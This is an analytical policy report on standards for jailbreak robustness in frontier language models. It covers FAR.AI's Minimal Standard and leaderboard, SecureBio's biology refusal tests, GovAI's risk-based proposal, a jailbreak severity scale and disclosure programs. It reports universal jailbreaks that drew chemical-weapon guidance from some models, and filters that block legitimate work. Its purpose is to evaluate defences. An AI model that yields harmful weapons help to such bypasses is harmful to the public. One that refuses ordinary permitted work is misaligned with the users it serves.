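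Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87% between the first generation and the latest. That figure compares the latest generation's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% increase reported in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The increase was 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 and wasn't statistically significant. In the newer comparison, the old design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop is closer to a third. Two of the other designs refused less than the latest one.

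Even so, a company can no longer easily argue that filters cost too much to run, because an extra 1% of computing is small next to the cost of the model itself. The bigger burdens are now probably the legitimate work that filters block and the labour of building and updating them.

### An index that counts both sides

The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026, combines five evaluations, including one of its own that tests whether models still refuse under common attack techniques. It measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones on the same subjects. The score is an average of the two, weighted toward refusals.

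If refusing harmful requests counted twice as much as answering harmless ones in a weighted average, a model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100. A model that refused 90% of the harmful requests and answered 95% of the harmless ones would score about 92. But a model that answered every harmless request and refused only 40% of the harmful ones would score 60, less than the model that refused everything. That ranking may be right when the subject is nerve agents, but it depends heavily on the weights.

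Artificial Analysis tests hosted models through their developers' own services, so an outer filter can raise a model's score by stopping harmful requests and lower it by stopping harmless ones. FAR.AI's method measures only the first effect, but it combines attack techniques far more extensively, though Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated attacks later.

The first version of the index focuses on harms that almost everybody condemns and that have no legitimate use. That makes the right answer easy to agree on, but much of the work Fable 5 blocks is in areas like virology and penetration testing, where the same request can come from a professional or an attacker. A model could therefore do well on the index and still be of little use to a vaccine researcher. Artificial Analysis says future versions will cover more nuanced harms.

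## Why the minimum is set by existing practice

FAR.AI bases the Minimal Standard on what some developers already achieve, without first working out how much security would be enough. Its argument runs like this:

1. An attacker who gets a refusal from one model will try another, so the public's safety depends heavily on the weakest capable models within reach.
2. Deciding how much robustness is enough is hard, but setting a minimum is much easier.
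3. Some developers already stop the listed attacks, using published methods.
4. A developer whose model fails could therefore have done better.

Two academics have supported parts of this. Anka Reuel, a Stanford computer scientist who specializes in AI policy, wants every developer to adopt safety measures like those of Anthropic and OpenAI. She argued that the two companies' results show a company can stop these attacks, which raises the question of why others don't use the same defenses. Stephen Casper, a Harvard computer scientist, predicted that any major misuse incident in the next few years will almost certainly involve a system without state-of-the-art safeguards. That is an informed guess, and his support isn't entirely independent because he has co-written a paper with Gleave on attacking safeguards.

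### The weakest model within reach

Stricter safeguards on some models won't stop an attacker who can switch to a less protected model that is just as capable. Capability matters because someone who breaks a model's safeguards gets only what that model can do. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore refers to the least protected "reachable, frontier models", not the least protected models of any kind. Grok 4.5 fits that description, since F5 Labs scored its general capability at about nine-tenths of Claude Fable 5's.

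This is also why FAR.AI wants a shared minimum. If only SpaceXAI fixed its safeguards, an attacker with FAR.AI's tools could switch to Gemini 3.1 Pro and pay about $278 instead of $58. The attacker would be much worse off only if Google improved its safeguards too.

Some dangerous people use several models. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found evidence that members of Boko Haram have used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan violent attacks. This shows that they know about the alternatives, though not that a refusal made them switch.

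In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attacker gains by trying different models. Their benchmark, built at SecureBio, includes 398 biology questions that models shouldn't answer for the general public. They put the questions to 52 models without any jailbreak. The most permissive, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of them. Adding a second model raised the total to 384, and six models together answered 388. An attacker therefore gains much more from finding one model with weak safeguards than from combining several, as FAR.AI's argument assumes.

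Switching among leading hosted models helped less. Marshall and colleagues retested four of these models in July 2026, and together the four answered about 60% of the questions. Claude Opus 4.8 contributed nothing to that total. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 to GPT-5.5 produced 9.3% more answers than GPT-5.5 alone. These figures don't measure danger directly, because nobody checked whether the answers were correct, and 149 of the questions concern research that SecureBio would let vetted scientists ask about.

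### Open-weight models

FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't cover open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3.1. If safety depends on the capable models with the weakest safeguards, the leaderboard may be leaving out the models that matter most.

Timm and colleagues say they tested only hosted models because open-weight models lack outer defenses, and add that an attacker can interfere directly with how an open-weight model produces an answer. That is a good reason to test open-weight models separately, since a test of layered defenses would probably fail all of them and show little about how they differ. But testing them separately doesn't make them any less useful to an attacker.

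FAR.AI's own methods show how useful jailbroken models can be. The jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro it used for its grading rubrics apparently gave usable-looking answers to all 360 requests, including answers that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withheld.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards much more easily than a closed model's, and can then use it without oversight. They may also be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Many open-weight models have weak safeguards even before anyone tampers with them. The best open-weight model in SecureBio's test, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1% of the dangerous questions, compared with 96.4% for the best closed model.

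The main counterargument is that the largest open-weight models are hard to use. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that running and altering them takes a lot of computing power and technical skill, so the risk comes mostly from well-resourced attackers. Those requirements are a barrier to a lone amateur with a laptop, but the same document notes that a single modification can give many people access to a model with compromised safeguards, so only one person needs the skill to remove them.

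Open-weight models are also less capable than the best closed ones, though not by much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at several months, and Marshall and colleagues cite an estimate of four. If four months is right, an attacker who couldn't break Claude Fable 5 when it came out in June 2026 might have had an open model of similar ability by October. Safeguards on hosted models then mainly keep attackers from using the newest abilities, and only for a few months. That delay can still be valuable, for example to software companies fixing flaws that a new model can find. Hosted models are also far easier to use, since an attacker needs only an account.

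A minimum based on existing practice may not work for open-weight models. If no developer has a defense that survives tampering, matching the best developer requires almost nothing. A standard based on risk would instead judge these models by the harm they could do after malicious fine-tuning (further training intended to remove the safeguards), as the Singapore Consensus suggests.

### Why a minimum is easier to set than a safe level

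A developer that wants to show that its model is safe enough can write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Timm and colleagues say this takes deep risk modelling, new safeguards and stringent testing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives an idea of the modelling involved. It breaks an attack down into a tree of possible paths and calculates the expected harm:

expected harm = Σ (probability of each outcome × harm from that outcome)

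Nobody knows the numbers that go into the formula. Suppose two experts agree that a certain attack would kill 100,000 people. One thinks a jailbroken model adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of the attack, and the other thinks it adds 1 in a million. The first expects 10 extra deaths a year and the second expects 0.1. They will disagree about how much a company should spend on safeguards, and there are too few past attacks to show who is right.

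Companies also have trouble with risk thresholds they set themselves. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. Its current policy doesn't specify in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed either. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anthropic has acknowledged that "many models already" meet the higher threshold if you take its wording at face value.

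FAR.AI does not need these estimates, because it only has to list some attacks and find out whether other companies' models withstand them. Timm and colleagues are therefore right that a minimum is easier to set, but the reason is that it does not establish how much danger remains.

### How hard it is to catch up

FAR.AI says in its announcement that security is "a choice, not a limit of technology". Two of the four companies had already made models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks, so the technology exists. But a company that chooses security may still need a long time to build defenses that work.

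Even with a paper on how to build a filter, a rival developer still has to write its own rules, generate training data, hire people to attack the result, and adjust the filter until it stops blocking ordinary users. Timm and colleagues say that developers can reach the standard "at low cost", but it is more believable when they say that the strongest safeguards took more than a year of repeated improvement and that security requires sufficient investment.

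But Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have had that much time. Anthropic described its classifiers publicly in February 2025, about 17 months before FAR.AI's test, and a company that started work then could also have learned from Anthropic's mistakes. A new developer with its first capable model has a better excuse for weak safeguards, although it could still delay the release until they improve.

Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and gave this as a reason for not running a disclosure program for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. The two sides may be talking about different tasks, since a company can probably block a newly reported type of jailbreak quickly, but building safeguards that withstand all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks takes longer, as FAR.AI's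 own figure of "more than a year" suggests. Even so, the need for long-term work is a poor reason not to accept reports, because a company can fix individual jailbreaks in the meantime.

SecureBio's results show that Google can make big changes quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the dangerous biology questions in May 2026 and 73.5% on July 2. None of the May refusals came from the system around the model, but nearly all of the July ones did, so Google had probably switched on an outer filter, though it may have spent much longer developing it. The share of harmless questions the model answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. If Google can block dangerous biology questions this way without refusing many more harmless ones, it is reasonable to ask why it hadn't done the same for chemistry.

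(FAR.AI tested Gemini in the week of June 29, so this filter may be the reason it found no universal jailbreak there in biology. A test in May might have gone worse for Google.)

The case against SpaceXAI is stronger. Barton-Cooper reports sending the company a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The company sent only an automated reply. Nine months later, FAR.AI still found universal jailbreaks for chemical weapons in Grok 4.5. This is only one researcher's account, but it suggests that the problem was a lack of effort rather than of published methods.

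Davies reached a similar conclusion from the UK AI Security Institute's testing. Some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while other providers' took about five hours, and improvement came mainly from effort and investment rather than from more capable models. FAR.AI's conclusion that a failing developer could have done better therefore seems fair for Google and SpaceXAI, although catching up takes more work and money than FAR.AI implies.

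### What common practice can prove

When courts decide whether a company was careful enough, they often look at what similar companies do. A famous American case shows the value and limits of that approach.

In March 1928, two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale struck off New Jersey. Each tug lost a barge. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning of stronger winds the evening before, but neither crew heard it because the masters' private radios were broken and the tugs' owner hadn't supplied any. Four other tows had already taken shelter after an earlier, milder forecast. When the barge and cargo owners sought compensation, the court had to consider whether the tugs' owner could argue in its defense that most tug companies didn't supply radios either.

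In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand ruled that an industry's common practice does not settle what counts as reasonable care. Common practice is usually a good guide, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. He added that some precautions are so important that a company has no excuse for omitting them, even if every other company does the same.

Hand also made an argument close to FAR.AI's. Only one company supplied its tugs with radios, so there was no general custom to follow. But he wrote that when some companies have thought a device necessary, the court could at least say that "they were right, and the others too slack". In FAR.AI's test, Anthropic and OpenAI are like the company with radios. Courts still reason similarly. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, they generally treat a failure to follow safety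 standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence.

The comparison is weaker on the burden of taking precautions. Hand noted that a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, so the tugs' owner had little reason not to buy one. Safeguards against jailbreaks take much more work and sometimes block legitimate users, so a company has more to weigh up. The safeguards may still be worthwhile, because the possible harm is much greater than the loss of two barges.

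The ruling means that common practice can be used to show that a company is careless, but not that it is careful enough. FAR.AI likewise says in its announcement that meeting the standard doesn't certify a model as secure, but that "falling short of it" is "telling". A buyer can therefore use the standard to reject a model, but needs other evidence before trusting one.

The whole AI industry seems to lag in some respects. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 companies' written safety policies on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that combined the best parts of every policy would score about 50%. The study graded documents rather than working safeguards, and young industries tend to do badly by the standards of old ones. But the results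 show how far the best existing practice can fall below the standards of more experienced industries.

SecureBio found that most of the 52 models answered every question on one dangerous theme, which Marshall and colleagues keep secret for safety. Even the four models with the best overall refusal scores failed to refuse up to 83% of them. Basing a standard on what other developers block gives no reason to require protection on this theme, since hardly any developer provides it. Marshall and colleagues also favor a shared minimum, but they warn that if every company adopts the same approach, all may have the same blind spots.

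### A standard that rises with capability

Sudarshan and Righetti wrote an alternative proposal for GovAI, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. It makes the amount of protection depend on how much a model could help someone cause biological harm.

| | Minimal Standard | GovAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the requirement | What other developers achieve | How much harm the model could enable |
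| When it gets stricter | When FAR.AI publishes a new version | When the model's biological uplift increases |
| Attackers it considers | People using prepared attacks | Several kinds of attacker |
| Harmless requests | Ignored | Developers report how many the model refuses |
| Subjects | CBRNE and cyber | Biology |

Under GovAI's proposal, developers would report separately on each major way they offer a model, since customers on different plans or platforms may get different safeguards. They would also report how easily someone can get past the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards, including its accuracy, which FAR.AI's test leaves out. Evaluators could then combine the results into "safeguard levels" and judge whether a product is secure enough against, say, a lone amateur or a well-funded group.

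Sudarshan and Righetti's proposal is less finished than the Minimal Standard. They say developers can act on their seven recommendations now, but they call the broader framework preliminary, and it leaves many questions for evaluators to answer. This supports FAR.AI's claim that a minimum is much easier to set than a safe level.

The two approaches give different results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's reports place the model below its critical capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the point at which Google thinks a model could pose a serious risk without strong safeguards. Gemini therefore doesn't yet need the strongest protection under Google's approach, although Google added some as a precaution. It still fails FAR.AI's standard, because FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks in both the chemical domain and the radiological and nuclear domain.

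Both judgments could be correct, because a model can be easy to jailbreak and still lack the knowledge to help much with a weapon. If Google has measured Gemini's abilities correctly, stricter filters would inconvenience chemists and prevent little harm. But if Google is wrong, attackers can easily extract whatever dangerous knowledge the model has.

FAR.AI's approach seems better in this case because a mistake about Gemini's abilities could cause so much harm. Google is judging its own model, and Anthropic's trouble with the wording of its threshold shows how vague these thresholds can be. Google's weapons threshold also doesn't cover explosives or cyberattacks, and FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Gemini in both areas.

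For a more capable model, a standard based on risk can be stricter than the Minimal Standard. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks, but SecureBio concluded that the model could give some people substantial help with biology if its filters were off. GovAI's approach could require such a model to withstand experts who adapt their attacks, which version 1.0 of the Minimal Standard doesn't require of any model.

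### Whether the minimum will keep rising

A standard based on existing practice should rise as the best developers improve, but how fast depends on how many of them must use a defense before it counts as existing practice. Timm and colleagues refer to defenses "already widely deployed in the industry", which suggests that use by one company isn't enough.

Suppose four companies' models can hold off a skilled attacker for 40, 30, 5 and 1 hours, and the minimum is the longest time that at least two of them achieve. The minimum is then 30 hours. The leader can't raise it alone, so it stays at 30 if the leader improves to 80 hours. If the second company improves to 40, the minimum rises to 40.

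The leading companies have a commercial reason to want a higher minimum, because their rivals would have to spend money to catch up. They also have reasons to improve that are unrelated to FAR.AI. For example, Anthropic retrained its classifier after a jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, before FAR.AI had published any ranking.

But the leaderboard gives them little reason to go further. The $14,000 lower bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would stay the same if either company made its model ten times as hard to break. A company that cares mainly about its ranking could stop there and spend the money on something else. Testing with stronger attacks would help, since the top models would no longer all get the same result.

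Existing practice can also get worse. Between May and July 2026, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on SecureBio's dangerous questions fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, and Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. If the minimum followed current practice, it could fall too. FAR.AI's fixed list of attacks prevents that, because a model has to withstand the same attacks even if other companies have weakened their safeguards. Testing against the list doesn't detect every change, though. FAR.AI's test produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in the same week that SecureBio recorded the model's lower refusal rate.

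Timm and colleagues promise to expand the standard as attackers and defenders develop new tools and as "increasing model capabilities present new risks". The last reason is based on risk rather than existing practice. If FAR.AI acts on it, the standard could require protection that no developer yet provides. If a company then failed the standard, FAR.AI could no longer say that its competitors had already solved the problem.

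## Whether developers or governments have adopted it

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of any developer committing to the Minimal Standard, or of any government writing it into a rule or a contract.

A developer can meet the standard without adopting it, because its existing safeguards may already do what the standard requires, even if nobody there has read it. Mentioning the standard shows only that a developer knows about it. Others can hold the developer to the standard only if it has promised to follow it.

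The defenses of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol predate the standard. FAR.AI tested both models about two weeks before publishing it, and Timm and colleagues trace their defenses to systems that Anthropic and OpenAI deployed in 2025. Committing to the standard would still help, because safeguards can weaken, as GPT-5.5's apparently did in SecureBio's tests. A company that committed would have to keep testing its models against the listed attacks and account for any that succeeded.

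### What the developers said

In their comments, neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind promised to meet the standard. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said the findings "reflect the sustained investment we've made in our safeguards" and that the company keeps developing them as attacks become more sophisticated. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to the same reporter's request for comment. Google DeepMind's Rohin Shah objected that jailbreaks differ in severity and said the company was constantly working to improve its safeguards.

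FAR.AI gave Google and SpaceXAI the unredacted report and the full transcripts of sample jailbreaks, so they could fix particular weaknesses without endorsing the standard. Google and OpenAI had made fixes in 2025 after FAR.AI reported problems, and *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* called their cooperation encouraging. Grok's much better score on F5 Labs' later leaderboard might be due to similar fixes, but there is no public evidence that FAR.AI's report prompted them.

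All four companies have released new models since July and could have announced a commitment with each release. A long system card could still contain a passing mention of the standard, but a company that had adopted it would probably want buyers to know, and FAR.AI would want to announce its first adopter. FAR.AI publicized no adopter in September, though it did publicize research on AI persuasion, a successful attack on the coding tool Qoder and a meeting on AI-enabled terrorism held alongside the UN General Assembly.

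Four months is a short time for a large company to adopt an outside standard, so the lack of commitments doesn't show that developers have rejected it.

### What FAR.AI wants governments to do with it

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard in public procurement, use it to decide where to spend limited testing budgets, and refer to it when they coordinate internationally. There is no public sign that any government has done so.

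Procurement is probably the quickest route to adoption, since a government can set conditions on what it buys without passing a law. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, points out that new weapons must pass procurement standards, safety reviews and independent testing before deployment. It says there are no equivalent rules for AI, although the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work.

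Under a procurement rule, the contract would need to say that the supplier's public models must meet the standard too. FAR.AI worries about members of the public with ordinary accounts, not civil servants, so the rule would achieve very little if a company sold the government a specially protected version and left its public model unchanged.

FAR.AI's results are most useful for budgeting tests of the weaker models. They suggest that a tester with a few weeks for Gemini 3.1 Pro should test chemistry before biology. They give much less guidance on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where FAR.AI's prepared attacks found no weaknesses in any domain. Those models may need the most expert attention, because they are very capable and the prepared attacks can't find their remaining weaknesses.

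The leaderboard has a bigger gap for international use because it leaves out open-weight models, which an international safety agreement would most need to cover. FAR.AI has promised to add a section on them. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that if every US developer adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. He thinks countries could plausibly agree on common safety standards and enforce them by making access to each other's markets conditional on meeting them.

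FAR.AI has good access to at least one government body that could use the standard. According to AI Frontiers' short profile *Adam Gleave*, FAR.AI tests released models for the EU AI Office, and Gleave is an expert on the Scientific Panel for the EU's AI Act. But a government that adopted the standard would want other groups to be able to run the test. Otherwise FAR.AI would write the rules, judge the results and possibly be paid for the testing.

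### Voluntary promises and legal requirements

When the leaderboard came out, Gleave told a reporter that "AI models right now are less regulated than restaurants," and he dismissed as nonsense the idea that AI companies could regulate themselves.

FAR.AI's results only partly support him. Google and SpaceXAI left four of the five domains poorly protected when nobody was forcing them to do better, but both did well in biology, the focus of the industry's voluntary commitments. If that focus is why, voluntary commitments can work when they cover a specific danger, and the problem is that they covered too few dangers.

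In the US, state laws in California and New York require frontier developers to publish safety reports, and an Illinois law will soon require outside audits of their safety practices. A developer can publish a report or hire an auditor and still have a model that is easy to jailbreak. An auditor in Illinois could choose to use the Minimal Standard as a test.

The White House is also preparing standards. Six companies, including all four that FAR.AI ranked, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines implement voluntary commitments the companies signed with President Trump in September.

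Those standards could cover safeguards, but the phrase "internal controls" leaves that unclear. In auditing, it usually means the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff follow its rules, such as specifying who must approve a release and who keeps the test results. Such a standard might require a company to test its safeguards before every launch without setting a minimum strength for them. FAR.AI's list of attacks could provide that minimum, although there is no public indication that the White House is considering it.

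*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* goes further by proposing that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the national laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as the US already does for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. They would publish the levels within six months, and independent examiners would check that companies complied. As in GovAI's proposal, the requirements would depend on how dangerous a model is rather than on what other developers already do. The Minimal Standard could still serve as a test for the lowest level that requires protection against misuse.

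### The scale that developers did help build

Developers have been more willing to work on a shared way to rate individual jailbreaks. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and its partners in Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity initiative. The scale is meant to let companies and governments discuss the risk from a jailbreak in the same terms.

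The person rating a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What gets a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Help they could get elsewhere |
| Breadth | How many different hacking tasks it works on | A jailbreak that works on a single software flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | A technique that only an expert at prompting AI models can use |
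| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work to find it |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different kinds of skill. A jailbreak might produce work that impresses a professional hacker but require an expert in AI models to use. It would then score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

The four scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic can raise the level, for example if the weakness will take a long time to fix or becomes more dangerous in combination with another, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

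Under that last rule, a jailbreak's rating can change over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak would be rated level 0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

This makes sense for measuring the extra harm from one jailbreak, but it could let each company cite the others' weak safeguards as a reason not to worry about its own. If an attacker can already get the same help from another company's poorly protected model, a jailbreak of a better model adds little and gets a low rating. FAR.AI's standard doesn't allow that excuse, because a model has to withstand the same attacks whatever its competitors do.

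In June, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic said gave attackers no more help than other public models would. If Anthropic was right, the jailbreak would be level 0 on the scale because of this axis. Anthropic drafted the scale after that dispute, so it had an obvious interest in a rule that treats such cases as minor. The rule may still be right, but somebody other than the developer should decide how much help a jailbreak adds.

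The Frontier Model Forum published its own version in November. Ferreira compares it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to rank software flaws. The Forum's factors correspond to the first three of Anthropic's axes. The Forum's members include OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic, so the idea now has support beyond the company that first published it.

A severity scale rates individual jailbreaks, so it can't replace the Minimal Standard, which tests a whole model. A company could carefully grade every jailbreak it receives and still sell a model with hundreds of them. But a severity rating would help with Shah's complaint that FAR.AI counts all universal jailbreaks alike. Gleave supports Anthropic's scale, and he and Barton-Cooper want developers to extend the work to other catastrophic risks.

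### Where to report a jailbreak

The Minimal Standard requires models to withstand "known" jailbreaks, so a company that committed to it would need a way to hear about them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report one.

Both companies run bounty programs that pay outsiders for finding flaws related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Researchers have to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a grade based on criteria the company doesn't reveal. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from discussing jailbreaks without its permission, even ones it has already fixed. The terms also don't make clear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell the other companies. That is a serious defect if an attacker can switch to another company's model.

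Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is much better. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies, but Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened this channel because of the government's action against Fable 5, since the danger from chemical or biological weapons is at least as great as the danger from cyberattacks.

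Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. Google directs people to buttons inside its product that let them mark an answer as unsafe but not explain the method that produced it. SpaceXAI provides an email address, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply from it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading criteria, accept reports year-round and limit non-disclosure agreements so researchers can warn governments and other affected companies. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive each report, grade it, alert every affected developer at once and let the researcher publish after a fixed period. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI,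 a tool that sends reports about AI systems to that center, but its success depends on developers taking part.

Gleave has seen how reluctant developers are to share information directly. At a FAR.AI workshop, someone proposed that companies notify each other before training a model that reasons in a form people can't read. The proposal met resistance over fears of leaking intellectual property, even though the notice would have revealed nothing about the method. Gleave concludes that coordination will probably need a third party.

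### Why the severity scale has gone further

No developer has explained publicly why it has or hasn't committed to the Minimal Standard, so any explanation is partly guesswork. Google and SpaceXAI may well be reluctant because they would have to improve their safeguards in several domains and admit that they had fallen short. Those reasons don't apply to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models already withstood the test.

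For those two, the most likely reason is that a promise would bring more risk than benefit. Buyers can already see both companies' good results on the leaderboard. FAR.AI also plans to make the standard stricter, so a company that promised to follow future versions would be agreeing to requirements it hasn't seen. It could promise to meet only version 1.0, but a single new combination of listed techniques might still put it in breach.

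A breach could matter in court. Legal scholars have warned since 2024 that developers may avoid documenting risks because the record could help someone prove negligence, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest the same fear leads companies to ignore jailbreak reports. A public commitment would create a similar risk, since a victim's lawyer could quote it after an attack. Staying silent offers only limited protection because courts look at common practice anyway.

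Developers also helped write the severity scale, and using it doesn't publicly mark any company as a failure. The scale met an immediate need, because after the US government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic had a strong reason to agree with officials on how serious a jailbreak is. Companies have had no comparable pressure to adopt the Minimal Standard.

FAR.AI also has competitors. Gray Swan has published results for 54 models on its tests of chemical and biological safeguards, and Artificial Analysis launched its safety index with industry partners. A developer that wants an outside score can choose among several and has little reason to commit to one before customers or governments ask for it.
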